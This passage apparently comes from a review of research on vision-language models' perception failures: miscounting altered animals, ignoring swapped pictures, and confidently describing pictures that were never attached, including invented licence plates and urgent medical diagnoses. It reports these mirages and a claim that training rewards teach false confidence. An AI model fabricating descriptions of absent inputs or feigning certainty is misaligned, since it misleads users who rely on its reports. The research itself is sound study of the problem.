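Spacing matters, so it is tempting to conclude that the image encoder blurs the picture. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues checked this with linear probes on two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5-vision (4.2 billion):

1. They drew 11,100 new pictures of two circles and set aside 8,880 for training, 1,110 for tuning and 1,110 for testing. They also drew 6,300 pictures of crossing lines and divided them in a similar way.
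2. They ran each picture through the model's image encoder, which they left unchanged, and averaged the vectors for all the patches into a single vector.
3. They trained a logistic regression on these vectors. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability for each answer, such as "overlapping".
4. They repeated the procedure one stage later, after the small network that passes the picture on to the language part.

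The probes were right at least 99.47% of the time at the encoder and at least 99.58% at the later stage, while the complete models scored between 33% and 84% on the same two tasks. For these pictures, the detail was therefore still present at both stages. Larger image files also made little difference to the four commercial models, although a system that shrinks pictures before encoding them would not benefit from a larger file.

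A successful probe shows only that a classifier can extract the answer after training on thousands of labelled examples of one question. The language part had no such training, and it has to answer any question a user might ask. What a probe learns also depends on its training pictures. Probes trained on circles that nearly touched or barely overlapped worked perfectly on easier pictures, but probes trained on the easier pictures did poorly on the close cases, evidently because they had learned a cruder cue.

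The probes also covered only the two simplest tasks. A vector may encode whether two circles overlap without encoding how many rings are in a chain of nine or where a coloured path leads. The 58.07% average also came from different models than the ones with nearly perfect probes. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues argue that if small models retain the information, large ones probably do too, which is reasonable but untested.

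The spacing results and the probe results are compatible. A narrow gap may change the encoder's output only slightly. A classifier built to detect that change will find it, while a general-purpose language component may respond only to bigger differences. If so, the models' vision was poor in practice because of how they used the encoder's output.

### One leg too many

The Olympic rings suggested that a model can give a familiar number instead of the true one. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Vision Language Models are Biased* by changing one countable feature of well-known subjects to make five-legged pumas, three-legged chickens, an Adidas logo with four stripes and an Audi logo with five rings. They also altered flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and made patterned grids with one odd cell. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs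 does this animal have?"

The main test covered five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across the seven kinds of subject, with 6.13% for logos and 2.12% for animals. For animals, 94.14% of answers gave the normal number of legs. The perfect scores on normal animals therefore don't show that the models counted, since a model could get them by giving the usual number without counting.

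GPT-5, the most recent model to do well in the paper, scored 30.72% overall. It counted correctly in 84.72% of the altered chess positions but only 4.76% of the altered animals. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these figures too are for an earlier generation of models.

In an online study with 78 participants, people who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second were correct 50% of the time, and about a third of their answers gave the animal's normal number of legs, the same mistake the models made.

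Vo and colleagues also varied the instructions and the pictures. The figures are averages over the five models and all seven kinds of subject.

| Condition | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 17.05% |
| Model told to double-check its answer | 19.75% |
| Model told to ignore prior knowledge and rely on the picture | 18.92% |
| Subject's name written above the picture | 12.56% |
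| Background removed | 38.14% |

Telling models to double-check raised their accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points. This counts somewhat against the unused-ability explanation, which predicts that a model will find its error when asked to look again. Even when Vo and colleagues placed the normal animal beside the altered one and asked whether the two had the same number of legs, the models correctly said no for only 11.76% of pairs.

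### How a familiar answer can override a picture

Relying on prior knowledge is not foolish in itself. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a pictured dog has five legs and not four are

(odds before looking) × (how much likelier this picture is if the dog has five legs).

Suppose one pictured dog in a million has five legs, and the evidence a system extracts from a picture is a thousand times more likely if the dog has five legs than if it has four. The odds are still about a thousand to one in favour of four. A system that weighed the evidence perfectly would answer "four" and be wrong about nearly every picture in this test, because the researchers deliberately chose the rare cases.

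Vision-language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but their language part has learned from a huge amount of text in which dogs have four legs, which makes "4" a likely next word whatever the picture shows. The table fits this account. Writing the subject's name above the picture strengthens the association and lowers accuracy, while removing the background weakens it and raises accuracy. Double-checking adds no new evidence, so the answer rarely changes. The larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models, which had presumably memorised more, also gave the familiar answer more often (68% of the time, against 53% for the smaller one).

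However, a person who looks for two seconds sees the fifth leg so clearly that it outweighs any expectation of four legs. Either the models receive weaker evidence than people do, or they give good evidence too little weight.

Vo and colleagues used linear probes to find out which, again on the small LLaVA-OneVision model. A probe on its encoder distinguished five-legged mammals from four-legged ones 95.26% of the time. A probe on the last layer of the language part, just before the answer, was still correct 89.08% of the time. But the complete model answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

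The probe might have picked up traces of editing, because an image generator had edited the extra legs into the pictures. A control with plain rectangles drawn by code largely addresses this concern. The encoder probe distinguished four rectangles from five 99.42% of the time, but the complete model did so only 65.52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Four rectangles are no more familiar than five, so prior knowledge can't explain the model's failure. The model must also have been bad at turning what its encoder retained into a number.

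An experiment with hints supports this. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini examples of normal and five-legged animals and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the familiar "four" fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. With the same hints, GPT-4.1 reached 60.81% accuracy. Expecting four legs seems to have been the main obstacle for GPT-4.1, while o4-mini also had trouble counting.

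Models trained to point did much better. Moondream-2B, which has only 2 billion parameters, marks the position of each object it counts, and it scored 74.36% on the altered animals. Molmo-72B, which can answer with or without pointing, averaged 48.90% on the animals but reached 90.11% when it pointed. Merely prompting the five main models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

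### Assigning errors to perception or knowledge

A wrong answer about a picture doesn't show where the process failed. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, whose lead author is a different Vo, describes a way to locate the failure for questions that need outside facts, such as where an insect lives.

The researchers first replace the photograph with a blank white image and discard any question that at least one of their four models can still answer. For the remaining questions, they ask the model whether the picture shows the right object and, separately, whether it shows each of three wrong ones. The model must say yes to the right object and no to the other three, which random guessing would achieve one time in 16. One model failed this check on a photograph of Mukden Palace in Shenyang. It mistook the building for the Forbidden City and so placed it in Beijing.

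If the model recognises the object but still answers wrongly, the researchers put the name into the question, so "What year was this actor born?" becomes "What year was Tom Cruise born?" A correct answer suggests that the model had the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture, while another wrong answer suggests that it lacks the fact. To study poor image quality as a separate cause, the researchers blur and compress photographs until the model no longer recognises what they show.

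The labels have some practical value. In one trial, matching the remedy to the predicted failure, such as by repairing the image or supplying the missing fact, raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. However, the researchers warn that the labels come from behavioural tests and do not prove what caused an error.

The method also doesn't suit pictures of animals with an extra leg. A model shown a five-legged puma would pass the recognition check by identifying the animal as a puma. Naming it in the question would probably not help, since names in the question made Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini less accurate across the altered pictures. The procedure would then classify the error as a missing fact, although the model has learned how many legs pumas have and missed a visible detail that contradicts that fact. A check for such cases has to test whether the model detects the detail itself,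 for example by showing it each leg separately.

Correct answers also need checking, because a model can misperceive an image and still answer correctly. Kanade and Ganu (2026), in *Do You See Me*, paired 150 visual logic puzzles with simple questions about what the pictures contained, such as the number of triangles. They then examined the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models on these puzzles. In 29% of its correct responses, the reasoning included a misperception. Only 54.8% of the correct responses were free of errors of any kind.

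The misread detail may not have mattered to the puzzle, or the model may have guessed correctly from the options. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer. In each case, the model missed its own visual error, and the final score doesn't show it. The 29% comes from one 2024 model and a small set of puzzles, so it can't be used to estimate the current rate.

On the main benchmark that Kanade and Ganu built afterwards, people averaged 94% on flat drawings and 97% on three-dimensional scenes. None of the 11 models, the latest from 2025, averaged above 56% on either.

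### The miscounted triangles

In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), ordinary software drew the shapes and the models only had to count them. Sina's report on the study, *AI数不清楚自己画过的三角形* (1 December 2026), says in its headline that AI cannot count the triangles it has drawn itself, which the study did not test. The study is still important here because most of its models date from 2026.

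Chen and colleagues propose that models often detect every object but lose track of which ones they have already counted. The researchers call this the reference gap. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, described ellipses by vague locations such as "on the left side" and counted one of them twice. When the researchers printed a number above every shape, the model listed the ellipses by number and got the total right.

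Chen and colleagues' evidence that the models see the shapes comes from Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. It counted all the shapes in a scene correctly 96.5% of the time, including in all 130 scenes with 20 or fewer shapes. When the researchers cropped out single shapes and asked whether each belonged to a given class, it was right 95.9% of the time. But when they asked how many shapes of one class a scene contained, it was right only 72.0% of the time. They conclude that most of the counting errors do not come from misreading individual shapes.

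That conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers. Scenes contained 19 shapes on average. If a model has an independent 4.1% chance of misjudging each shape, it gets all 19 right in only about 45% of scenes (0.959 to the power of 19). Misread shapes could therefore account for every miscount. The estimate is rough because some shapes are much easier to confuse than others, but it removes the contrast the argument depends on.

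The numbering experiment is better evidence because the printed numbers leave the shapes unchanged and give no hint of the answer, yet they raised accuracy for all five models. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-VL gained about 17 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 6. Shading the shapes raised accuracy by only 1.7 points on average, and grid lines lowered it by 4.1, so adding marks does not in itself raise accuracy. Gemini may have gained less because it had often invented its own numbering on the plain pictures.

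Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found a similar effect in BlindTest. GPT-4o counted the rows and columns of a grid correctly 26% of the time when the cells were empty and 53% of the time when each cell contained a word. They suggest that tables with text are more familiar to the model, but the words may also have helped it keep track of its position in the grid.

For Claude Opus 4.7, the 6-point gain removes only about a fifth of the errors. The rest could come from misread shapes or from the counting rules, under which a square also counts as a rectangle and a parallelogram. The model had much more trouble with clock faces. Only 10.6% of the times it stated for individual clocks were within five minutes of the correct time, and this rose to 28.6% when the researchers printed the hours on the dial. GPT-5.4-mini got 90.3% of its stated times right on the plain dials, but it gave no time for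 a third of the clocks. At least some leading models of 2026 therefore still misread simple pictures, though their weak points differ.

### Poor perception or no understanding

The models failed on the extra-leg images because they had learned something true about animals, such as that dogs have four legs, and relied on it too heavily. A system that had learned nothing about dogs would not be biased toward answering four. The results therefore support the no-understanding explanation less well than they first appear to, even though the drop in scores from 100% to 2% fits its prediction that models will succeed on familiar cases and fail on unfamiliar ones.

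Failure on the altered animals is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand animals if success isn't a sign that it does. Moondream-2B, a tiny model that had learned to mark things before counting them, beat GPT-5 on this test by 74% to 5%, and nobody would infer that it has the better grasp of what a dog is. That result is a problem for anyone who argues that a memorised fact is not understanding, and that a model that really understood dogs would notice a fifth leg.

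The patterned grids also count against the no-understanding explanation. The task requires only looking at one odd cell, with no knowledge of the world, yet the five models were right only 22% of the time. More than half of their wrong answers matched the number that the surrounding pattern would suggest. The models evidently fill in what is expected even when the task doesn't involve facts about things like dogs and logos.

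Poor perception explains more, but its simplest form does not fit all the evidence. It explains the effect of spacing in BlindTest and probably Claude's trouble with clocks, but not why probes found the needed detail in the encoder, or why picture size had so little effect on the altered animals and logos. Tripling the width raised accuracy by less than three percentage points across all seven kinds of subject. Vo and colleagues also found a model that attended to all five rings of the altered Audi logo and still answered "4".

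Overall, the results are consistent with a fault between seeing and answering. The detail often reaches the language part of the model, but that part can't reliably pick out each item and keep track of it, so the model bases its answer on a familiar number or a nearby pattern. This resembles the unused-ability explanation, except that asking most of these models to look again helped little. That explanation closely fits only Molmo-72B, which could point to the legs but often didn't.

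## Pictures swapped or withheld without the model noticing

Telling models to double-check barely improved their leg counts, but many of them could not count the legs reliably in the first place. A fairer test would give a model a picture it can read and a mistaken description to correct. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a test, called VisualSwap, which changes the picture partway through the model's answer.

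### How the swap works

1. The model receives a picture and a question, and reasons its way to an answer. In one example, a geometry diagram marks an angle as 60°, and the model uses that number to work out another angle.
2. The researchers replace the diagram with a near-copy in which the marked angle is 50°, so the correct answer changes.
3. They add a sentence to the end of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. It begins "Wait, let me check the figure again".
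4. The model continues from there. If it reads the angle from the picture again, it should find 50° and correct its answer.

The test uses 800 pairs of pictures, 200 from each of four existing benchmarks covering mathematics, charts and university subjects. The model first receives a version of the benchmark's picture that annotators altered with an image generator, which is then replaced with the original. Five volunteers looked at 50 pairs each and found the important difference every time. They knew there was a difference to find, so this confirms that the changes are visible but doesn't measure how well people would do on the models' task.

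Shi and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from the Qwen, Kimi and ERNIE families. They could not run the swap on closed models, because their makers don't let outsiders insert text into the middle of an answer.

After each swap, the model processed its whole input again from the beginning, with the new picture in place of the old one. Only what the model had written about the first picture remained. Its input was therefore the same as if it had seen only the second picture and misread it. Although pictures do not change mid-answer in normal use, the test is fairer than it may seem because models do misread pictures in normal use.

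The misreadings are still unusual because they concern details that the model can usually read correctly. A model that misreads a faint line on its own may misread it again on a second look. VisualSwap therefore tests checking under favourable visual conditions, and its results don't show how often models correct mistakes they make on their own.

### One model through the test

Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the largest model in the study, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it received only the replacement pictures. After a swap, its accuracy was 34.1%. When the researchers instead ended the model's answer and added a user message, "Check the image again and re-examine," its accuracy with the same replacement pictures was 85.4%.

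| Qwen3-VL model | Replacement picture alone | Swap, then the model's "let me check" | Swap, then a request from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ordinary | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| 8B, thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| 235B, ordinary | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| 235B, thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The errors of the largest thinking model suggest that it mostly continued its earlier reasoning. It had answered 675 of the 800 questions correctly for the first picture, but got 447 of those wrong after the swap. Of the 125 questions it had first got wrong, it got 80 wrong again, repeating the same mistake in 72 of them. In one of the study's examples, a model kept counting a purple cube after it had become cyan.

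A tendency to agree with users can't explain the recovery after a user's request, because a model in VisualSwap had to find the particular answer that fitted the new picture. By contrast, GPT-5 could accept Smith's false complaints about its labels without looking at anything.

A further experiment makes poor perception an unlikely explanation. Shi and colleagues replaced the first picture with a completely unrelated one and counted how often the model mentioned the change. A model doesn't need sharp vision to notice that a geometry diagram has been replaced by a different kind of picture. Yet the 235B thinking model mentioned the change in only 35.6% of cases after writing "let me check" on its own, compared with 98.3% when the user asked it to check.

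The inserted sentence did not cause the poor results either. Similar phrases appeared in 96.9% of the same model's ordinary answers, and when the researchers swapped the picture at one of those phrases instead, accuracy was 35.3%, almost the same as before. Writing "wait" can help text models catch their own mistakes, but these models seldom corrected themselves after writing it.

### Why thinking models did worse

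Thinking models lost more accuracy than ordinary ones in every family. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 percentage points, while the ordinary version lost 17.9. For ERNIE-4.5-VL, the losses were 60.3 and 34.3 points. Two thinking models based on the older Qwen2.5-VL lost 21.8 and 29.3 points, much closer to the ordinary model's 19.3.

Larger models did not do better either. The ordinary Qwen3-VL models lost around 20 points at every size, while the thinking models' loss rose from 39.4 points for the smallest to 54.6 for the largest.

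Shi and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reasoning. To test this, they varied how much of the model's first reasoning they kept before swapping the picture. On the questions from MathVerse, a geometry benchmark, the 235B thinking model scored 96.5% with none of its earlier reasoning, 58.5% with a quarter of it, 39.0% with half and 22.5% with all of it.

However, a longer excerpt also contains more false statements about the new picture and, near the end, a complete argument for the wrong answer. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of this misleading content. Adding an equally long passage that made no claims about the picture would separate them. Length alone is also an unlikely cause. When a user asked the model to look again, it reached 97.0% on the same questions, even though Shi and colleagues describe the earlier reasoning as still present in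 full.

### How much the models attended to the picture

The researchers measured attention to see what changed when a user made the request. For each new token, they added up the weights the model gave to all parts of the picture and averaged the total over the model's attention heads, the parallel units that each assign their own weights. They compared the 100 tokens before the intervention with the 100 after it. The paper gives no unit for the scores, but they are probably percentages of all attention.

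In one middle layer of the 235B thinking model, the score nearly doubled after the model's own "let me check", from 1.35 to 2.41, though Shi and colleagues describe this effect as negligible. After a user's request, the score rose from 0.65 to 2.85, and they emphasise that this increase is twice as large as the first.

The levels reached afterwards are also not far apart, at 2.41 and 2.85, and in another layer they are practically identical, at 1.20 and 1.21. Yet accuracy was 34.1% in one condition and 85.4% in the other. In the ordinary 8B model, a user's request left attention to the picture more than 40% higher than the model's own sentence did, but raised accuracy by only 11.6 points. The total amount of attention therefore can't explain much of the difference between models. Which part of the picture the model attends to may matter more, and the score doesn't distinguish between parts.

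The thinking models' starting scores of 1.35 and 0.65 are also puzzling. They should be about equal, as they are for the ordinary models, because the model has received the same picture and supposedly the same text just before each intervention. For thinking models, the two conditions may differ in some way besides who asks for the check.

Stronger evidence comes from changing attention directly. When Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weight on the picture for the rest of the answer, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% in the 8B thinking model and from 46.6% to 54.5% in the ordinary version. Low attention to the picture is therefore one cause of the failure. But doubling the weight recovered less than half of the accuracy the thinking model had lost, and its accuracy stayed well below the 67.5% it reached after a user's request. In the layers measured, attention was only 20 to 30% higher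 after that request than after the model's own sentence, so the request probably did something besides increase attention.

### A failure of control

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models can see the change but lack the control to use that ability. In the plain-language summary of *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, they write that "the ability to see was there all along". VisualSwap supports this unused-ability explanation better than the leg-counting experiments do, because the largest thinking model could read the replacement pictures and did so when a user asked it to check, but not after it told itself to check.

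The experiment shows less clearly which ability the user's request brings out. The request starts a new answer, and the model may solve the problem again without comparing the picture with its earlier reasoning. It would then score about as well as it does on the picture alone. Solving a problem twice is a useful way to catch errors, but it isn't the same as noticing one. The unrelated pictures provide better evidence of noticing, because with those the model had to remark on the change.

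Shi and colleagues also tried to find out which feature of the request matters. These are the results for the 235B thinking model:

| What followed the first reasoning | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|
| The model's own "let me check" | 34.1% |
| An empty message from the user | 37.9% |
| A warning, within the model's answer, that the image did not match | 47.8% |
| A request from the user to check the image | 85.4% |

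The third result is the most surprising, because the model still gave the wrong answer more often than not even though the inserted warning mentioned an image mismatch and called for a manual inspection. Neither a new turn nor a meaningful instruction was enough on its own.

Training may explain this, though nobody has tested it. In the reasoning that models learn from, phrases like "let me verify" may usually come before a confirmation, while a user who asks for a second look has often spotted a mistake. A model that had learned this pattern would treat its own "let me verify" and a user's request to look again as different instructions. Shi and colleagues suggest training models on examples in which the earlier reasoning conflicts with the picture, or rewarding them for attending to the picture during checks.

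The conclusion remains a guess for closed models. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the researchers could run only the half of the experiment in which a user sends the new picture and asks the model to re-examine it. Gemini scored 86.1% in that test, compared with 88.5% normally. Because the user openly supplied the second picture, the result doesn't show whether Gemini checks pictures properly by itself. Also, someone who thinks understanding a picture includes going back to it when one's own description is wrong would count a failure of control as a failure of understanding.

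### Descriptions of pictures that do not exist

In VisualSwap, the model's own text influenced its answer more than the picture did. Models sometimes describe a picture when given only a question about it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about pictures without attaching any. They call a confident answer that describes a nonexistent picture a mirage.

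The questions cover 20 categories, from chest X-rays to newspapers and circuit diagrams. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate, BYR 3342. It put the size of a crowd at exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with details that fit the tissue it named. The models tested, including the 2025 models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

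That figure may be somewhat too high because of how Asadi and colleagues counted mirages. They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned a missing picture or expressed any uncertainty, and counted every other response as a mirage. That would include confident general answers that described nothing visible.

How often models produce mirages also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. With an added instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90 to 100% of the time. The same models noticed the missing picture more often in ordinary chat applications than through programming interfaces, but stating that there was one attachment largely removed this advantage.

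The medical examples are the most worrying. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of nonexistent medical picture, 200 times each. In most responses it diagnosed a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. "Normal" and no diagnosis were also common responses. The model had been misinformed, because the prompt included a statement that a picture was attached, which some software adds automatically. The same could happen in practice if an upload failed and the software didn't report it.

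None of the four explanations for missed errors was designed for missing pictures. The model has no detail to misperceive, and a picture's absence is easy to detect in principle because the input contains no picture tokens. The unused-ability explanation comes closest, and it predicts that training could remove the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports a test that supports this prediction. When the company removed the pictures from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

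OpenAI blames training rewards, which can teach a model to sound confident when it is uncertain or unable to do the task. The 9% seems to conflict with the high rates in *Mirage*, which also tested GPT-5, but OpenAI tested GPT-5 with thinking, on a single kind of picture and with different prompts. The difference suggests that a mirage rate depends on the combination of model, question and prompt, and that GPT-5's training had not taught it to check consistently whether a picture was there.

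### Benchmark scores without pictures

A mirage can also contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks of picture and video questions, with and without the visual material. Their mirage score is the accuracy without the visual material divided by the accuracy with it. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones near the top.

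The mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, contained only yes-or-no questions in this test, so a model that scored 70% with pictures and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 71%. The underlying figures are more informative, and the table gives them for two of the models, using counts from a later stage of the study, along with the results on a "cleaned" version of each benchmark.

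| Benchmark and model | Guessing | Without pictures | With pictures | With pictures, cleaned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects), GPT-5.1 | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), GPT-5.1 | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy), GPT-5.1 | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
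| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

Both models scored far above chance even without the pictures, which is a serious problem for benchmarks meant to measure vision. But the pictures also helped a lot, raising Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 36 to 40 points on all three benchmarks.

Asadi and colleagues state that, in every case they tested, models scored more points without pictures than they gained when the pictures were added. The counts in the table contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, perhaps because they come from a separate run. If we subtract the 25% expected from guessing on MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 also gained more from the pictures (28.1 points) than from the text (22.9 points).

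To make the cleaned version, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without seeing the picture, which was about three quarters of them. Many of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions.

The remaining questions are also unusual because all three models got every one wrong when given only the text. Some may have wording that suggests a wrong option, which could help explain why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on the cleaned version of MicroVQA even with the pictures. The lower scores therefore reflect both the removal of easy questions and the selection of misleading ones. Asadi and colleagues say that the results should be used only to compare the models involved in the cleaning.

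They also compared two ways of leaving out the picture. In one, GPT-5.1 received the question as if the picture were there. In the other, the prompt said that the picture had been removed and asked for a best guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told that the picture was missing. In MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

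Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two modes, and that describing an imaginary picture gives it access to associations that it doesn't use when guessing. But the request to guess also changed the task in other ways, for instance by asking the model to write down its reasons. Asking for reasons in both conditions would help control for this. Whatever the explanation, benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need a picture, and this method will miss some of them.

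Familiarity with the benchmarks may explain part of the result. Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate without pictures when it was told the benchmark's name, as expected if it had learned patterns from published questions. The prompts in the main comparison included benchmark names, so accuracy without pictures might have been lower with neutral prompts.

### The text model that beat radiologists

For the most widely quoted result in *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process pictures. They used 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions that the creators of ReXVQA had kept private, the model scored higher than all the leading vision-language models, and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. Its written explanations resembled those of models that had received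 the X-rays.

Alibaba released the language model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. It must instead have learned patterns in the questions. Question writers may, for example, mention a disease more often when it is present, or phrase correct options more cautiously than wrong ones. A model can learn such habits from 100,000 examples, but a radiologist would have no reason to look for them.

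In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus cites this result first in arguing that today's leading models do not understand what they see. He then argues that many jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques.

The X-ray result can't support that conclusion by itself. The model that beat the radiologists was neither a leading model nor a vision-language model, and nobody thought it could see. Its success shows that ReXVQA scores are poor evidence of visual understanding, even for models that do receive the X-rays. This removes one reason to believe that those models understand X-rays, but it doesn't show that they don't. Asadi and colleagues say that they "do not claim that models never use images".

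High benchmark scores, which people often cite as evidence that vision-language models understand pictures, are good evidence only if the same model has also been tested without the pictures and scored much lower. By that standard, Gemini 3 Pro's results on the three benchmarks in the table are evidence that it uses pictures, though weaker evidence than its full scores suggest.

### Looking for mirages inside a model

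More troubling, a model may ignore a picture it has received and describe an imaginary one. Its answer would look the same as if it had used the picture. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this from the internal numbers of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

They first had each model answer every question with and without its picture. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the one given with the picture as a likely mirage. If, without the picture, the model had said it couldn't answer, they labelled its response with the picture as genuine. They left out unclear cases.

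The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write four paraphrases of each question. Sometimes one version led to a likely mirage and another to a genuine response. These pairs share a picture and have nearly the same wording, so a probe can't separate them by topic.

On pairs from VQA-RAD, linear probes on the language part's internal numbers were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier that used only the words of the responses was right 62% and 59% of the time, respectively. The probes found only a weak signal on the other two benchmarks, where they scored between 57% and 68% and, for Ovis on MedXpertQA, barely beat the word classifier.

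It is also uncertain what the signal represents. If a model examines an X-ray carefully and calls it normal, but would have said the same without seeing it, the labelling rule counts its answer as a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are approximate and their evidence is correlational.

Another kind of probe, which used the difference between a model's internal numbers with and without the picture, reached 97% accuracy for Ovis and 96% for Qwen on VQA-RAD. But the researchers had also defined the labels by comparing the model's responses with and without the picture. The internal numbers will be similar both times if the model writes nearly the same text, but not if it says it can't see anything when the picture is missing. The probe could score well just by detecting whether the text changed, so the high accuracy adds little evidence.

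The probes detected no sign of mirages in the image encoder. For the matched pairs, this result was inevitable, because both questions in a pair come with the same picture and the encoder processes the picture without the question. Its output is therefore the same in both cases, so the result for these pairs doesn't show that the fault arises later.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the picture. In the other, it builds something like a false picture internally and answers from that. To separate the two, they measured how much the question's text helps the model towards the correct answer:

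log(probability of the correct answer given the question) − log(probability of the correct answer given only "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question typically made the correct answer about a third less probable. The question text helps the model little on VQA-RAD, and the researchers think mirages on that benchmark are more likely to involve a false internal picture.

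This fits the better probe results on VQA-RAD, but the evidence is indirect. When the researchers divided the questions from the other two benchmarks by whether a person would need the picture to answer them, the probes did no better than before. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the supposed false picture inside the model and seeing whether the answer changed too.

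### Teaching models to decline

Later work found that mirages remained common but were fairly easy to reduce. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 vision-language models on about 19,000 examples, some with an unrelated, blank or noisy image. When the models had no relevant picture, they produced mirages in 57.3 to 75.0% of cases.

Miah and colleagues added a separate detector that decides whether to release each answer. It uses CLIP, an existing model that measures how well a picture matches a text, and tracks how well the question matches the parts of the picture across CLIP's layers. The detector reduced the mirage rate to 7.5% without examining the answering model's internal numbers, so the mismatch between picture and question must be fairly easy to detect from the input. The answering models either failed to detect it or answered anyway.

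*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) traces the problem to training. Models learn from questions with valid pictures, so they aren't taught what to do when the picture is blank or wrong. They respond as if they had filled in the missing picture from the question.

The proposed remedy trains small components added to the language part, starting with teaching them to distinguish the correct picture for a question from incorrect ones. Across ten base models, it reduced mirage rates from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1% and eliminated mirages on blank images. The unused-ability explanation predicts that training only the language part would bring an improvement, which would be hard to achieve if the image encoder had lost the necessary information.

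The remaining mirages involved wrong pictures from the same field as the right one. These are harder to tell apart, so poor perception may still play a part. The trained models also declined some questions about valid pictures. A model that refused every question would have a mirage rate of zero, so the drop in mirages reflects better checking only to the extent that the models still answer when they have the right picture.

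## Film posters copied correctly but described wrongly

An AI system may not know what is in a picture it has just drawn. West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* that the ability to produce something is a good sign of understanding in people, but not in AI. People usually have to understand a subject before they can produce expert work on it. Generative models train directly on reproducing such work, so they may learn to produce things they can't interpret.

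The hypothesis compares a model with a person who is equally good at producing something. If g is skill at producing an output and u is skill at interpreting outputs of that kind, then for a given task

g(human) = g(model) implies u(human) − u(model) > ε,

where ε is a reasonably large amount. So if a person and a model write equally good summaries, the person should be much better at recognising a good one.

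West and colleagues tested this by asking models to choose the right answer from several candidates and to answer questions about finished outputs. On 10 of 13 text datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at producing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of an article, it was always correct if the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong.

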